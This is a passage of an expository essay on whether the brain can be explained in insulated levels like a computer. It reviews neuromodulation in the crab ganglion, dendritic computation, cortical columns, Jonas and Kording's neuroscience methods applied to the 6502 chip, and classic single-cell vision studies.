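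### One circuit, several rhythms

The same ganglion also provides some of the best evidence against Minsky. A neuromodulator is a chemical that changes how cells and synapses respond, often for much longer than a spike lasts. According to *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, neuromodulators reach the crustacean ganglion in the blood and from neurons whose cell bodies lie in neighbouring ganglia.

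In a 1999 paper in NJIT's *Welcome to the STG Library*, Dawn Blitz and colleagues showed how much these neurons can change. They studied three kinds of modulatory neuron in crabs, all of which release a small protein called proctolin, each with a different set of other chemicals. When they activated one kind at a time, each produced its own version of the pyloric rhythm. One kind also started a second rhythm, which works the teeth inside the crab's stomach. The ganglion's wiring was the same throughout, so no one could have predicted from the wiring diagram alone which rhythm the crab would produce.

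Minsky said that the chemicals are not important, which is wrong for this circuit. A defender could answer that a modulator is just another input, like the shift key on a keyboard, which changes what every other key does. I think this is reasonable when there are few modulators and each has a steady effect, because a researcher can add a line to the wiring diagram for each one. It works less well when modulators combine, or when the same modulator affects different animals differently.

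Modulators can also reduce the differences between individual animals' rhythms, as the comodulation study found when several were present together at moderate concentrations. In this case, the chemistry helps make behaviour uniform enough that a higher-level description could omit the chemistry.

### How much one neuron computes

Real cortical neurons are more complicated than McCulloch and Pitts's threshold units. They receive thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, which have their own ion channels. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; journal version 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how complicated this makes the cell by training artificial networks to imitate it.

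"Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks" starts with a simple model neuron that only adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit between input and output predicted its spikes to the millisecond almost perfectly. The paper then turns to a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with its full tree of dendrites. Networks of many sizes were trained to predict when this simulated cell fired in response to random patterns of input. On new input, a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer scored 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The simpler designs tested failed.

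To find out what made the cell hard to imitate, the researchers removed its NMDA receptors. These channels pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so nearby active synapses strengthen each other's effects. Without them, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated the cell just as well. A single branch with nine synapses and NMDA receptors needed only four hidden units. One of these units responded most when the synapses fired in order from the tip of the branch inwards.

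*In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the brain research centre where the work was done, said that it takes 600 to 900 simple artificial units to model one cortical neuron. The estimate came from a network built by Beniaguev and colleagues, who had warned that a smaller one might exist. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. The original network had about ten million adjustable numbers. Theirs had about 53,000, and a version that first adds up neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, had about 8,000. They made the network smaller by giving it slowly fading memories, which a neuron also has. But they could not make it as simple as a threshold unit. It needed 10 to 20 such memories, and it did much worse without the hidden layer that combines the inputs.

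Human neurons may be even more complicated. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which networks of the same size imitated a model of a human neuron less accurately than they imitated a model of the corresponding rat neuron. All of these results come from simulated cells, so they depend on how well the simulations match living cells.

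Gidon and colleagues began by putting one electrode into the cell body of a neuron in living tissue and another into one of its dendrites, as far as several tenths of a millimetre away. When they injected current into the dendrite, it produced its own calcium-dependent spikes. These were tallest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them, and they shrank as the current increased. In one cell, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the cell body fire, while weaker and stronger currents did not. On the average curve the team fitted, a dendritic spike at twice the threshold current would reach only about 8 percent of its greatest height.

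A part that responds to a moderate input and ignores a strong one can compute exclusive-or ("a or b, and not both"), the two-point problem that a single-layer perceptron cannot solve. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation based on their recordings, using a model dendrite with two sets of 25 synapses. Either set alone triggered a large dendritic spike, but both together triggered a much smaller one. They did not show a person's neuron using exclusive-or to solve a problem. In their own diagram of the cell, the dendrite computes exclusive-or and the cell body computes plain "or". In remarks reprinted by ECN Berlin, Matthew Larkum, who led the work, acknowledged that nobody yet knows how these dendrites behave in a fully active brain.

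A neuron is not a simple switch, then, and a small circuit would be a better comparison. This matters a lot to anyone who counts neurons to estimate how much a brain can compute. It weakens the idea of insulation less than one might expect, because Spieler and colleagues' network reproduces the output of an elaborate simulation with a few thousand parameters. Someone modeling a larger circuit could use the network in place of the cell and ignore the channels, as the shopkeeper ignores the transistors. But the replacement would be good only for conditions like those in the training data. Ketamine, for example, blocks NMDA receptors, so a network trained on an undrugged cell would presumably make bad predictions for a drugged one.

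### Cortical columns

Minsky expected columns of neurons to provide the insulation, so he did not need single neurons to be simple or well insulated. The idea of the column comes from Vernon Mountcastle's 1950s recordings from the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch. When he pushed an electrode straight down through the cortex, the cells it met tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. When he moved it sideways, the responses changed abruptly about every half millimetre. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found similar groupings in the visual cortex, and Mountcastle came to think of the column as the basic unit of the whole cortex.

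*Columnar connectome* defends this view. It describes columns as modules of tens of thousands of neurons that respond most strongly to the same stimulus, though they are not identical. Columns in Minsky's version are much smaller, with a few hundred or a thousand neurons.

Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence in 2005 and came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function", as quoted in *The life of the cortical column*. Their case rests largely on comparisons between animals. Rats and squirrels have cells that respond to lines at a particular angle, but they lack the columns that group such cells in cats and monkeys. Many primates have columns of cells that prefer the left or the right eye, but researchers found none in about 30 percent of the squirrel monkeys they examined. Adams and Horton (2006), in *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*,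 used this as a natural experiment. They recorded from nine squirrel monkeys to compare animals with and without the columns and, as their title indicates, found that cells that respond to one eye do not require them.

A more direct test would be to remove the columns from an animal and see what it could no longer do. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* explains that this is hard because mutations that disrupt columns often disrupt other wiring too. Columns might also be a by-product of development. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes Dale Purves and colleagues, who called such patterns "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation".

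Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, argue that researchers should stop treating the column as the cortex's building block, after seventy years in which better methods have failed to solve its problems. Many areas have no columns, and closely related animals differ in whether they have them. Anatomists also can't find the columns' edges. Mountcastle proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, whose cells would connect mainly with each other, but about 90 percent of their synapses are with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre away.

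This last finding is the most serious problem for Minsky. A flip-flop also gets its input from outside, but only through its set and reset wires. If most of a column's connections cross its borders, there is no obvious small set of inputs that controls it. Haueis and Margulies discuss a possible replacement for the column, the canonical microcircuit, which is a pattern of connections between cell types that repeats across the cortex. This might serve as Minsky's standard part, but it would be hard to insulate because it has no fixed borders.

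Neither side of this debate has really tested Minsky's proposal that a column holds a steady state and that only this state matters to the levels above. Mountcastle found that neighbouring cells respond alike, which is a different property, and a group of cells could hold a steady state without forming a column. Minsky's conjecture was reasonable when he made it, but the evidence since then gives little reason to believe it.

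### Designed levels and evolved ones

Chips have distinct levels because engineers keep them separate. Programmers don't know the people who lay out transistors, so both need a specification they can rely on. If a gate's output changes with the activity of its neighbours, engineers treat that as a fault and redesign the chip. Natural selection doesn't keep levels separate in this way, because an animal survives or dies as a whole. A side effect that helps the animal can spread even if it makes one level depend on the details of another.

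An experiment with an ordinary chip shows what can happen without the rule. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a program to evolve circuits on a chip whose wiring a computer can rearrange. The program tested how well each circuit could tell a low tone from a high one, kept the best circuits and altered them at random. After a few thousand rounds it produced a working circuit. Thompson found that some of its cells affected the result although no wire led from them to the output, and the circuit performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. These were standard transistors, so the insulation that Minsky admired comes from how engineers use transistors.

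Evolution may still favour some separation between parts because, as Minsky argued, a mutation with many side effects usually does harm. The lobster work suggests another way to limit this harm. Prinz and colleagues point out that if other parts can compensate, some mutations will have little effect even though the parts are not separate. Benster says in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that it is unknown whether the brain as a whole has anything like a chip's levels.

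The brain probably has levels, but details at a lower level sometimes affect the levels above, some more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in models of the pyloric circuit, the rhythm tolerates changes to the synapses better than changes to the channels within the cells. Researchers therefore have to find out which details they can leave out for each function. Minsky could still begin with a theory of the task, but when it predicts that two animals will behave alike and they don't, the cause may be several levels further down.

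For example, Marder and her colleagues changed the temperature, acidity and potassium around the pyloric circuit in crabs. All the animals coped well with large changes, and over that range a description of the rhythm could have left out the channels and still fit every crab. Under extreme conditions the rhythm broke down, and hidden differences between the animals began to show. To explain why one crab's rhythm fails where another's survives, a biologist has to examine the channels and synapses.

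## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

A computer chip has a blueprint, so a researcher can study the chip as if it were a brain and then check how much of the design the study recovered. A biologist who explains why one crab's rhythm fails has no blueprint to check the explanation against. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied a chip in this way, using the standard methods of neuroscience. It turned Minsky's comparison into an experiment, though the experiment tested the methods.

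### A radio and a computer

Two earlier writers had explored the idea through stories. One was the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik, in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He studied how cells kill themselves, a field that was producing about 10,000 papers a year, and he felt he understood it less and less. A mathematics teacher had once told him to test any approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair his wife's old Russian radio, which had about a hundred parts.

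Lazebnik's biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy many working radios and remove one part at a time. One of them discovers that the music stops without a long extendable rod, which becomes the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object that some radios need instead of the rod. The two groups argue until somebody notices a switch that determines whether the radio uses the rod or the graphite object.

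These biologists can replace a burnt-out part, because it looks different from a good one. They can't repair a radio whose parts are all present and correctly connected but badly tuned. Lazebnik thought an engineer could, because a circuit diagram gives the value of each part. He wanted biologists to adopt a similarly exact language. Most of the simulated lobster circuits failed because of their settings, which illustrates his point.

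In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) told a similar story. One group measures the heat from each part of a computer and learns to recognise machines with broken disk controllers. A neurophysiologist puts an electrode into the circuit that does arithmetic, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and announces a "number representation area". He is roughly right, but he can't say how the computer multiplies. Brown concluded that neuroscientists should test hypotheses about mechanisms, and added that he was not claiming the brain is a computer.

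Both stories are funny and fairly persuasive, but the writer decides what the imaginary scientists find, whereas Jonas and Kording had to accept the results of their analysis.

### The chip and its known design

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the console's original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation was too slow to play, so the games only started up and ran without a player.

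Engineers explain this chip in layers. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. It keeps the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers, and an arithmetic unit adds them. The unit's adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience methods would lead them towards this description.

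They first gave a computer program the connections between transistors' terminals and the distances between transistors in the part of the chip that contains three of its registers. The program sorted the transistors into types by their pattern of connections. One type was the clocked transistors, which hold stored bits. Two others mostly served as inverters, or "not" gates, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires.

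The chip has only one physical type of switching transistor, so these groups differ in the jobs their transistors do. The result seems better than Jonas and Kording's description of it as "superficially impressive", because identifying storage and inversion is a real step from transistors towards the design. But the program only produced the groups, and Jonas and Kording could say what each one did because they already knew the chip.

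### The Donkey Kong transistor

Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the chip one transistor at a time, forcing each one permanently on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Neuroscientists call such damage a lesion and use it to find out which functions a part is necessary for.

| Result of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
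| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two of the games fail | 200 |
| One of the games fails | 186 |

The counts add up to 3,511 transistors, one more than the chip has, so one of them must be slightly off. Jonas and Kording write of "eliminating" transistors, but they left each one stuck on rather than removing it, and removal might have given different numbers. "No effect" means only that the first picture appeared, so a fault that spoiled the game a minute later would count as harmless.

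Suppose disabling one of the 186 transistors in the last row stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games. That transistor only helps with some small operation, such as addition, so it would be a mistake to call it the Donkey Kong transistor.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Computers add in binary, where the columns stand for ones, twos, fours, eights, sixteens and so on. Suppose a stuck transistor prevents the adder from carrying a 1 from the eights column to the sixteens column. Then 9 plus 9 comes out as 2, while 3 plus 4 is still 7. If Donkey Kong has to add 9 and 9 before it can draw its first picture, and the other games add only small numbers at that stage, only Donkey Kong fails. The lesion result is correct and repeatable: Donkey Kong can't start without this transistor. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor is for Donkey Kong, because a fourth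 game that needed the same carry would fail too.

In their May 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. In the published version, they changed this to the more careful "uniquely necessary", which is true if the comparison is limited to the three games.

A second lesion would not necessarily reveal the mistake. Neuropsychologists put particular trust in a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another area does the reverse. If removing one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and removing another stopped only Space Invaders, the result would be a double dissociation. The two transistors would have different functions, but the difference need not have anything to do with what the games depict.

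Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned much more from lesions if the chip had been repeating a single operation. If it only added numbers, the harmful lesions would identify the adder and whatever the adder depends on. Animals rarely perform one operation in isolation, because even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement. Brains also reorganise after damage, so a patient may recover an ability that the lost tissue used to support. A lesion with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the area did nothing.

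### Recording from transistors

For the next group of methods, Jonas and Kording counted a transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. They started with tuning curves, which show how often a neuron fires at each value of some feature, such as the angle of a line. They plotted each transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the dot most recently drawn on the screen. They used the game Space Invaders for this because it gave the most even spread of brightness.

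The switching of a small number of transistors was strongly related to brightness. Some switched most at one particular brightness, much as a cell in the visual cortex might. Jonas and Kording showed five of these transistors and knew from the chip's design that none was directly connected with brightness. They suspected that the game goes through stages that differ in both what the chip is doing and how bright the picture is.

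The same thing can happen in a brain. A neuron with a sharp tuning curve may be calculating the feature, passing it on, or reacting to something that usually accompanies it. Minsky's remedy of having two theories works well here. An experimenter who suspects that a response depends on the stage of the game rather than on brightness can show the same stage at different brightnesses. One who suspects that a cell only passes a signal on can silence it and see what the animal still perceives.

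Jonas and Kording then looked for transistors that switched together. They picked 64 at random from those with close to average activity and recorded which were active at each moment in the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. The number active at any one moment varied in a way that independent transistors would not produce, even though most pairs had little or no correlation.

Weak correlations between pairs of transistors can add up to a strong effect across the group, because 64 transistors form 2,016 pairs. If every pair had a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the total would be 1 + 63 × 0.05, or about 4.2 times what it would be for independent transistors. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group effects in real neurons, and have hoped to learn from it how the neurons interact. The chip produces this combination with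 very simple interactions, so one can infer little from it alone about the kind of machine at work.

An electrode in the brain can also pick up the summed activity of many nearby cells, called the local field potential. Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching in several regions of the chip and smoothing the result. Each region had its own rhythms, and the signal's strength fell with frequency roughly as it does in brains. On the chip this pattern was a by-product of running the program, though some neuroscientists take it as a sign that a system is poised between order and disorder. Jonas and Kording had expected the signal to be concentrated at a few frequencies, but it contained a rich mixture of them, even though it came from a single kind of part.

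### Inferring connections and signals

Jonas and Kording applied Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger published in 1969, to these regional signals. To test whether X influences Y, a researcher predicts Y's next value twice, once from Y's past alone and once from the pasts of both X and Y. If adding X reliably reduces the errors, X "Granger-causes" Y. A falling barometer Granger-causes rain because it helps predict rain, even though it doesn't cause it. Their version also takes the other regions' pasts into account, but this helps with signals that share a common cause only if that cause is among the recorded regions.

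The resulting map was partly right. It correctly showed the instruction decoder influencing the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and the registers influencing the accumulator. But for Donkey Kong it also showed a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it omitted the accumulator's influence on the registers. A researcher without the blueprint could not have told the true links from the false ones. Kording said in *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), an online question session, that statisticians know such maps don't show causes, but that every experimentalist he had discussed them with wanted to read them that way.

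Finally, Jonas and Kording analysed all 3,510 transistors at once. Over 100,000 time steps, these give 351 million numbers, too many to inspect. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds a few shared signals, never below zero, whose weighted sums approximate each transistor's activity. This is a bit like describing what thousands of microphones at a party pick up as different mixtures of six voices. With six signals, about 621,000 numbers replace the 351 million. They chose six by hand because that gave the most interpretable results.

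Two of the six signals followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the wire that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it. These are important features of the design, but they don't explain how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording identified them by comparing the six signals with a list of 25 known ones. Neuroscientists have no such list for the brain. If they found a regular pulse that many parts follow, they might well guess that it was a clock, but they would have to test the guess by slowing the pulse down.

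### Objections from neuroscientists

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop in 2015, some people told him they had long wanted to do the experiment, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains are noisy, have many backup circuits and change whenever they learn. They also evolved, while a small team designed the chip.

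Noise is the weakest of these objections, because the simulated chip does exactly the same thing every time, which should make it easier to analyse. The objection about cell types is harder to dismiss, because a neuron's type can be a clue to its job that identical transistors don't provide. Jonas and Kording, however, counted the chip's single type of transistor as another advantage, since a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

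Redundancy matters mainly for the lesion experiments. About 55 percent of the chip's transistors stop at least one game when they fail, whereas a mammal can usually lose a neuron with no noticeable effect. Doctors and most experimenters study damage to whole areas, so destroying the entire adder would have been a closer match. Jonas and Kording accept that larger lesions might roughly separate functions, but they deny that locating a function amounts to understanding it.

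Sejnowski's point about learning is the most serious. On the chip, he said, software is separate from hardware, but in the brain "the software is the hardware". Everything peculiar to Donkey Kong was in the game's program, which the chip reads from outside, so there could not have been a Donkey Kong transistor, whatever the lesions seemed to show. But what a person has learned about faces or words is stored in brain tissue, where a lesion can destroy it. A lesion that removes a single skill is therefore better evidence of specialisation in a brain than in a 6502, though researchers still have to rule out explanations like the missing carry.

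Sejnowski also proposed the converse experiment of using a logic analyser, which records the digital signals on a chip's wires, to study a brain. He told Live Science in *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* (2017) that the tool is excellent for working out how chips function but would fail completely on a brain, because a brain isn't a digital chip. This is a fair warning against expecting one set of tools to suit every machine. It doesn't explain why Granger causality, for example, should be more reliable in a brain than on a chip, since researchers have recorded far fewer of the possible common causes in a brain.

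Jonas and Kording largely concede that three games are a poor range of behaviour. They could have written simple test programs for the chip but chose not to, since nobody can load a program into an animal. This constraint was too strict, because experimenters routinely train monkeys on two tasks that differ in one respect.

Jonas and Kording also used each method more or less once, without following up what it suggested. A working laboratory would combine methods, form a hypothesis and test it with more experiments on the animal. Because Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked, nobody had to figure it out. A harder test would give the simulator to a team that had never seen a chip's design, with a few years to run any experiments they liked. Jonas noticed that many colleagues accepted the criticism of every method except the one they used.

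Jonas and Kording also had no fixed standard for understanding and judged each result by eye. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) suggests that a person who claims to understand a circuit should be able to give the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in some desired new way, working from a short description rather than a stored copy of the whole system. The paper proves that no general procedure can do this for every circuit in its model. This doesn't rule out success on particular circuits, just as programmers can fix bugs even though no general procedure can find every bug in every program. The paper gives solutions for several small systems.

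### A method that did better

Kording later returned to the same chip with Wang in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022). They disturbed each transistor that behaved differently from the rest and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle, repeating this at hundreds of points while Donkey Kong ran. They then trained a neural network on ordinary recordings of pairs of transistors, with each pair labeled as causal or not, and tested it on transistors and periods that were not in the training data.

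They scored each method by average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every causal pair above every non-causal pair. Causal pairs are rare, about 300 out of 36,000 in one stretch of the game, so guessing would score about 0.01. Correlation and Granger causality each averaged 0.13, and the trained network averaged 0.48. The network did about as well on Space Invaders and slightly worse on Pitfall, though it wasn't trained on either game.

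So transistor recordings contain much more information about causes than the standard methods extract. But to extract it, Wang and Kording first needed thousands of interventions with known results. A neuroscientist would have to stimulate a great many cells before training a similar network, and the network might not work on another brain area. Wang and Kording's network also finds only causal links between pairs of transistors, and much more would be needed to discover that the chip has an adder.

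Surprisingly, the effect of disturbing a transistor depended on timing. Disturbing transistor 452, which acts on the chip's clock wire, affected almost nothing at one moment, a few transistors slightly later and a large number after that. Another transistor had no effect on any other at the moment tested, although wires connected it to its neighbours. The program's current step determines which of the influences made possible by the wiring actually occur.

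Other researchers have started to use the chip as a test case. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) includes the simulator in its survey of data for testing methods that infer causes. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes similar tests on artificial networks, which often have no agreed answer to check the results against.

### Whether transistors were the wrong level

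*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* draws a much larger conclusion from the chip experiment, arguing that a brain might be only the instrument through which a mind expresses itself, as a computer needs code from an outside author. The experiment doesn't support this. The program is itself a pattern of ons and offs in physical memory, and the simulation produced the games using only that pattern and the transistors.

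Jonas and Kording also did not show that transistors are the wrong level for explaining the chip. The Visual6502 team used photographs of the silicon to build a simulation that runs the games, which they could do because they already knew what a transistor does. An engineer with the team's wiring diagram could also find the adders, because engineers know what an adder looks like. Jonas and Kording make nearly the same point when they write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip has them.

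This supports Minsky's view that researchers need some idea of what to look for. But the useful idea here is about a component in the middle of the hierarchy, and a person could have it without any theory of Donkey Kong. In the PLOS session, Jonas said that collecting all the data and hoping algorithms will make sense of it "seems doomed to failure", but he also wanted better recordings, more reliable anatomy and quicker experiments on specific hypotheses. He thought the field paid too little attention to behaviour and to the problems that behaviour solves, which are the highest of David Marr's levels.

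The experiment did not test a top-down approach, such as asking a psychologist to explain the chip by studying the same three games. After watching Donkey Kong for a month, a psychologist could write down exactly how the barrels roll and when the player loses a life. Those rules would be far better for predicting the next barrel than a recording of 3,510 transistors. They would not help anyone find the registers, since the same chip also runs Pitfall, or repair an adder that has stopped carrying.

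## What single neurons and molecules have explained

Neuroscientists were recording from, destroying and stimulating brain cells decades before Jonas and Kording tried such methods on a chip. Minsky complained that this work does not lead to an understanding of thinking. But some of the results are very good, and they show fairly clearly how much a researcher can explain by starting from cells and molecules.

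### Barlow's neuron doctrine

Horace Barlow (1921–2020), a British neuroscientist who studied vision, made the case for single cells in his 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation*. In anatomy, the neuron doctrine is the finding that the brain consists of separate cells. Barlow borrowed the name for a bolder claim, that single cells are the right units for explaining perception. He summed it up in five statements that he called dogmas, which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. In plainer words:

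1. To understand what a nervous system does, study how its cells affect one another, and nothing larger or smaller.
2. The senses represent the world as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire. Development and experience match these features to patterns that recur in what the animal senses.
4. Perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
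5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

The second and third dogmas are about redundancy. Suppose a twig darkens twenty points in a row on the retina. Twenty neurons could each signal one dark point, but points in a row often go dark together, so most of those signals would add little information. One neuron that fires for the whole dark line conveys nearly as much with a twentieth of the activity.

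Barlow argued for the first dogma by pointing out that nothing else in the brain monitors what the cells are doing. Muscles contract because neurons fire, and those neurons fire because of other neurons. He concluded that an account of what each cell receives and passes on is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Nothing in a chip monitors the transistors either, and Jonas and Kording's complete record of the transistors' switching didn't give them a functional understanding of the chip.

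Barlow's other dogmas provide some of what such a record lacks. The second is a theory of what the senses are for, which an engineer could use to design a camera without knowing anything about neurons. Barlow's thinking was therefore less purely bottom-up than his first dogma suggests.

### The frog's eye

Barlow had worked on frogs' eyes in the early 1950s. A frog's retina has about a million receptors, and its half a million ganglion cells send signals to the brain through the optic nerve. Physiologists had tested ganglion cells with small spots of light. Some cells fired when a spot came on, some when it went off, and some at both moments.

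In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts suspected that spots of light were a poor test of a frog's vision. A frog leaps at small moving things, flees from its enemies mainly by sight, and will starve among food that doesn't move. So they showed it the kinds of things it might want to eat or escape from. They laid the frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth, placed an electrode in its optic nerve or where the nerve ends in the brain, and put an aluminium dome in front of one eye. They used a magnet outside the dome to move discs and other objects around the inside.

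They found four main groups of fibres. The last column gives the width of the area in which each fibre responds, in degrees of the frog's view. A thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide.

| Group | What makes a fibre fire | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | a sharp edge, moving or still | about 2° |
| Convexity detectors | a small dark object that has moved into the area | about 7° |
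| Moving-edge detectors | any visible edge, but only while it moves | about 12° |
| Dimming detectors | a drop in brightness | about 15° |

The most remarkable fibres, the convexity detectors, did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark square but fired when its corner entered the receptive field first. When Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, a convexity detector did not respond. It fired strongly when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and waved both. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

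The name "bug detector" is better supported than "Donkey Kong transistor" because the team tried many alternatives and changed one thing at a time. A fibre that fires for the corner of a square isn't strictly a bug detector, but most small dark things that move on their own in a pond are probably bugs.

Minsky could claim some credit for his side. Lettvin and colleagues got further than earlier physiologists because they considered what a frog uses its eyes for, and they thanked Oliver Selfridge, an early researcher in artificial intelligence whose pattern-recognising machines had helped to inspire the work. But no theory had predicted these four groups, and the team had to record from the fibres to find them. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) remembered that at first neither he nor Keffer Hartline, who had discovered the three responses to spots,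 believed much of the team's findings.

The result explains what the eye sends to the brain, but not why the frog leaps. Contrast detectors keep firing for the edges of objects that have stopped moving, so the brain should receive some signal about a motionless fly, yet the frog does not eat it. The reason must lie in the brain, perhaps in the part of the midbrain where the fibres end. Lettvin and colleagues also recorded from cells there, and none responded remotely like the fibres.

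### Lines in the cat's cortex

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in Baltimore in 1958. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled "how free we were from any idea" of what the cells might be doing. They planned to extend earlier work on the retina, so they showed the cats spots, but for about a month the cells did not respond. Then, after three or four hours with a single cell, they were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the apparatus when the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass, not the dot, and it responded to lines at that angle and few others.

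Hubel and Wiesel made one of the most important discoveries in neuroscience without the two theories that Minsky thought every experiment needs. Soon afterwards, though, they needed a hypothesis to work out what the cell was responding to.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from several hundred cells in 24 cats and studied 45 of them thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. They mapped where light made a cell fire more and where it made the cell fire less. In a common type, a long strip that excited the cell lay between two areas that inhibited it. Such a map accounts for the cell's preference for lines. As an invented example, take a square grid of nine points, where light on each point of the middle column adds 2 to the cell's input and light on each point of the outer columns subtracts 1:

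| Where the light falls | Total input |
|---|---|
| upright line, middle column | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| upright line, left column | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |
| level line, any row | −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 |
| single spot in the centre | 2 |
| the whole grid | 0 |

Real cells behaved much like this. One cell fired strongly for a vertical slit of light, weakly for a spot in the centre, and not at all for a horizontal slit or a spot covering the whole area.

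In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) studied 40 more cats and tried to explain how the brain builds such responses. Signals from the eye reach the cortex through a relay, the lateral geniculate body, whose cells respond to round spots. If a cortical cell gets its input from a row of these cells, it responds best to a line along the row. They called this a simple cell. They also found complex cells, which respond to a line at the right angle anywhere within a larger area, and suggested that each one gets input from many simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places.

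Hubel said in 1981 that the exact connections were still unknown. In 1995 Clay Reid and José-Manuel Alonso recorded from relay cells and simple cells at the same time and found that the connections largely matched the scheme. So this is a good explanation at the level of cells. It goes in two testable steps from cells that respond to spots to cells that respond to a line in any of several places.

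It doesn't explain why a brain should have cells that respond to lines. Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered an answer in 1996 with a computer program that learned to represent small pieces of nature photographs while keeping as few of its units active as possible. Many of the units came to respond to lines at particular angles, much like simple cells. The program followed a principle close to Barlow's second dogma and used no information about the anatomy of the cortex.

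In 1977 Hubel and Wiesel said that the primary visual cortex was probably understood in broad outline. Within a few years, Hubel's group and another found regularly spaced patches there, called blobs, whose cells have no preferred angle. In 2005 Olshausen and Field estimated that standard models accounted for only about 15 percent of what this area does, partly because experimenters tend to pick cells that fire a lot. *Wider Than the Sky* criticises the picture of orderly feature maps for its "deceitful clarity". Hubel and Wiesel had also not explained how a brain gets from detecting lines to recognising a chair.

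### A monkey's judgement and a single cell

Hubel and Wiesel's cats were anaesthetised and could not report what they saw. William Newsome, Kenneth Britten, Anthony Movshon and others trained rhesus monkeys to report which way dots on a screen were moving. Some of the dots move together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest move at random. The monkey indicates the direction it saw by looking towards one of two lights. The task is easy when half the dots move together, but when only a few percent do, the monkey often has to guess.

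Meanwhile the experimenters recorded from cells in MT, an area of the cortex where most cells fire more for one direction of motion than for others. They matched the position, speed and direction of the dots to each cell's preference. Newsome, Britten and Movshon (*Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, 1989) and Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (*The Analysis of Visual Motion*, 1992) then calculated how well an observer could do the task using only that cell's spikes.

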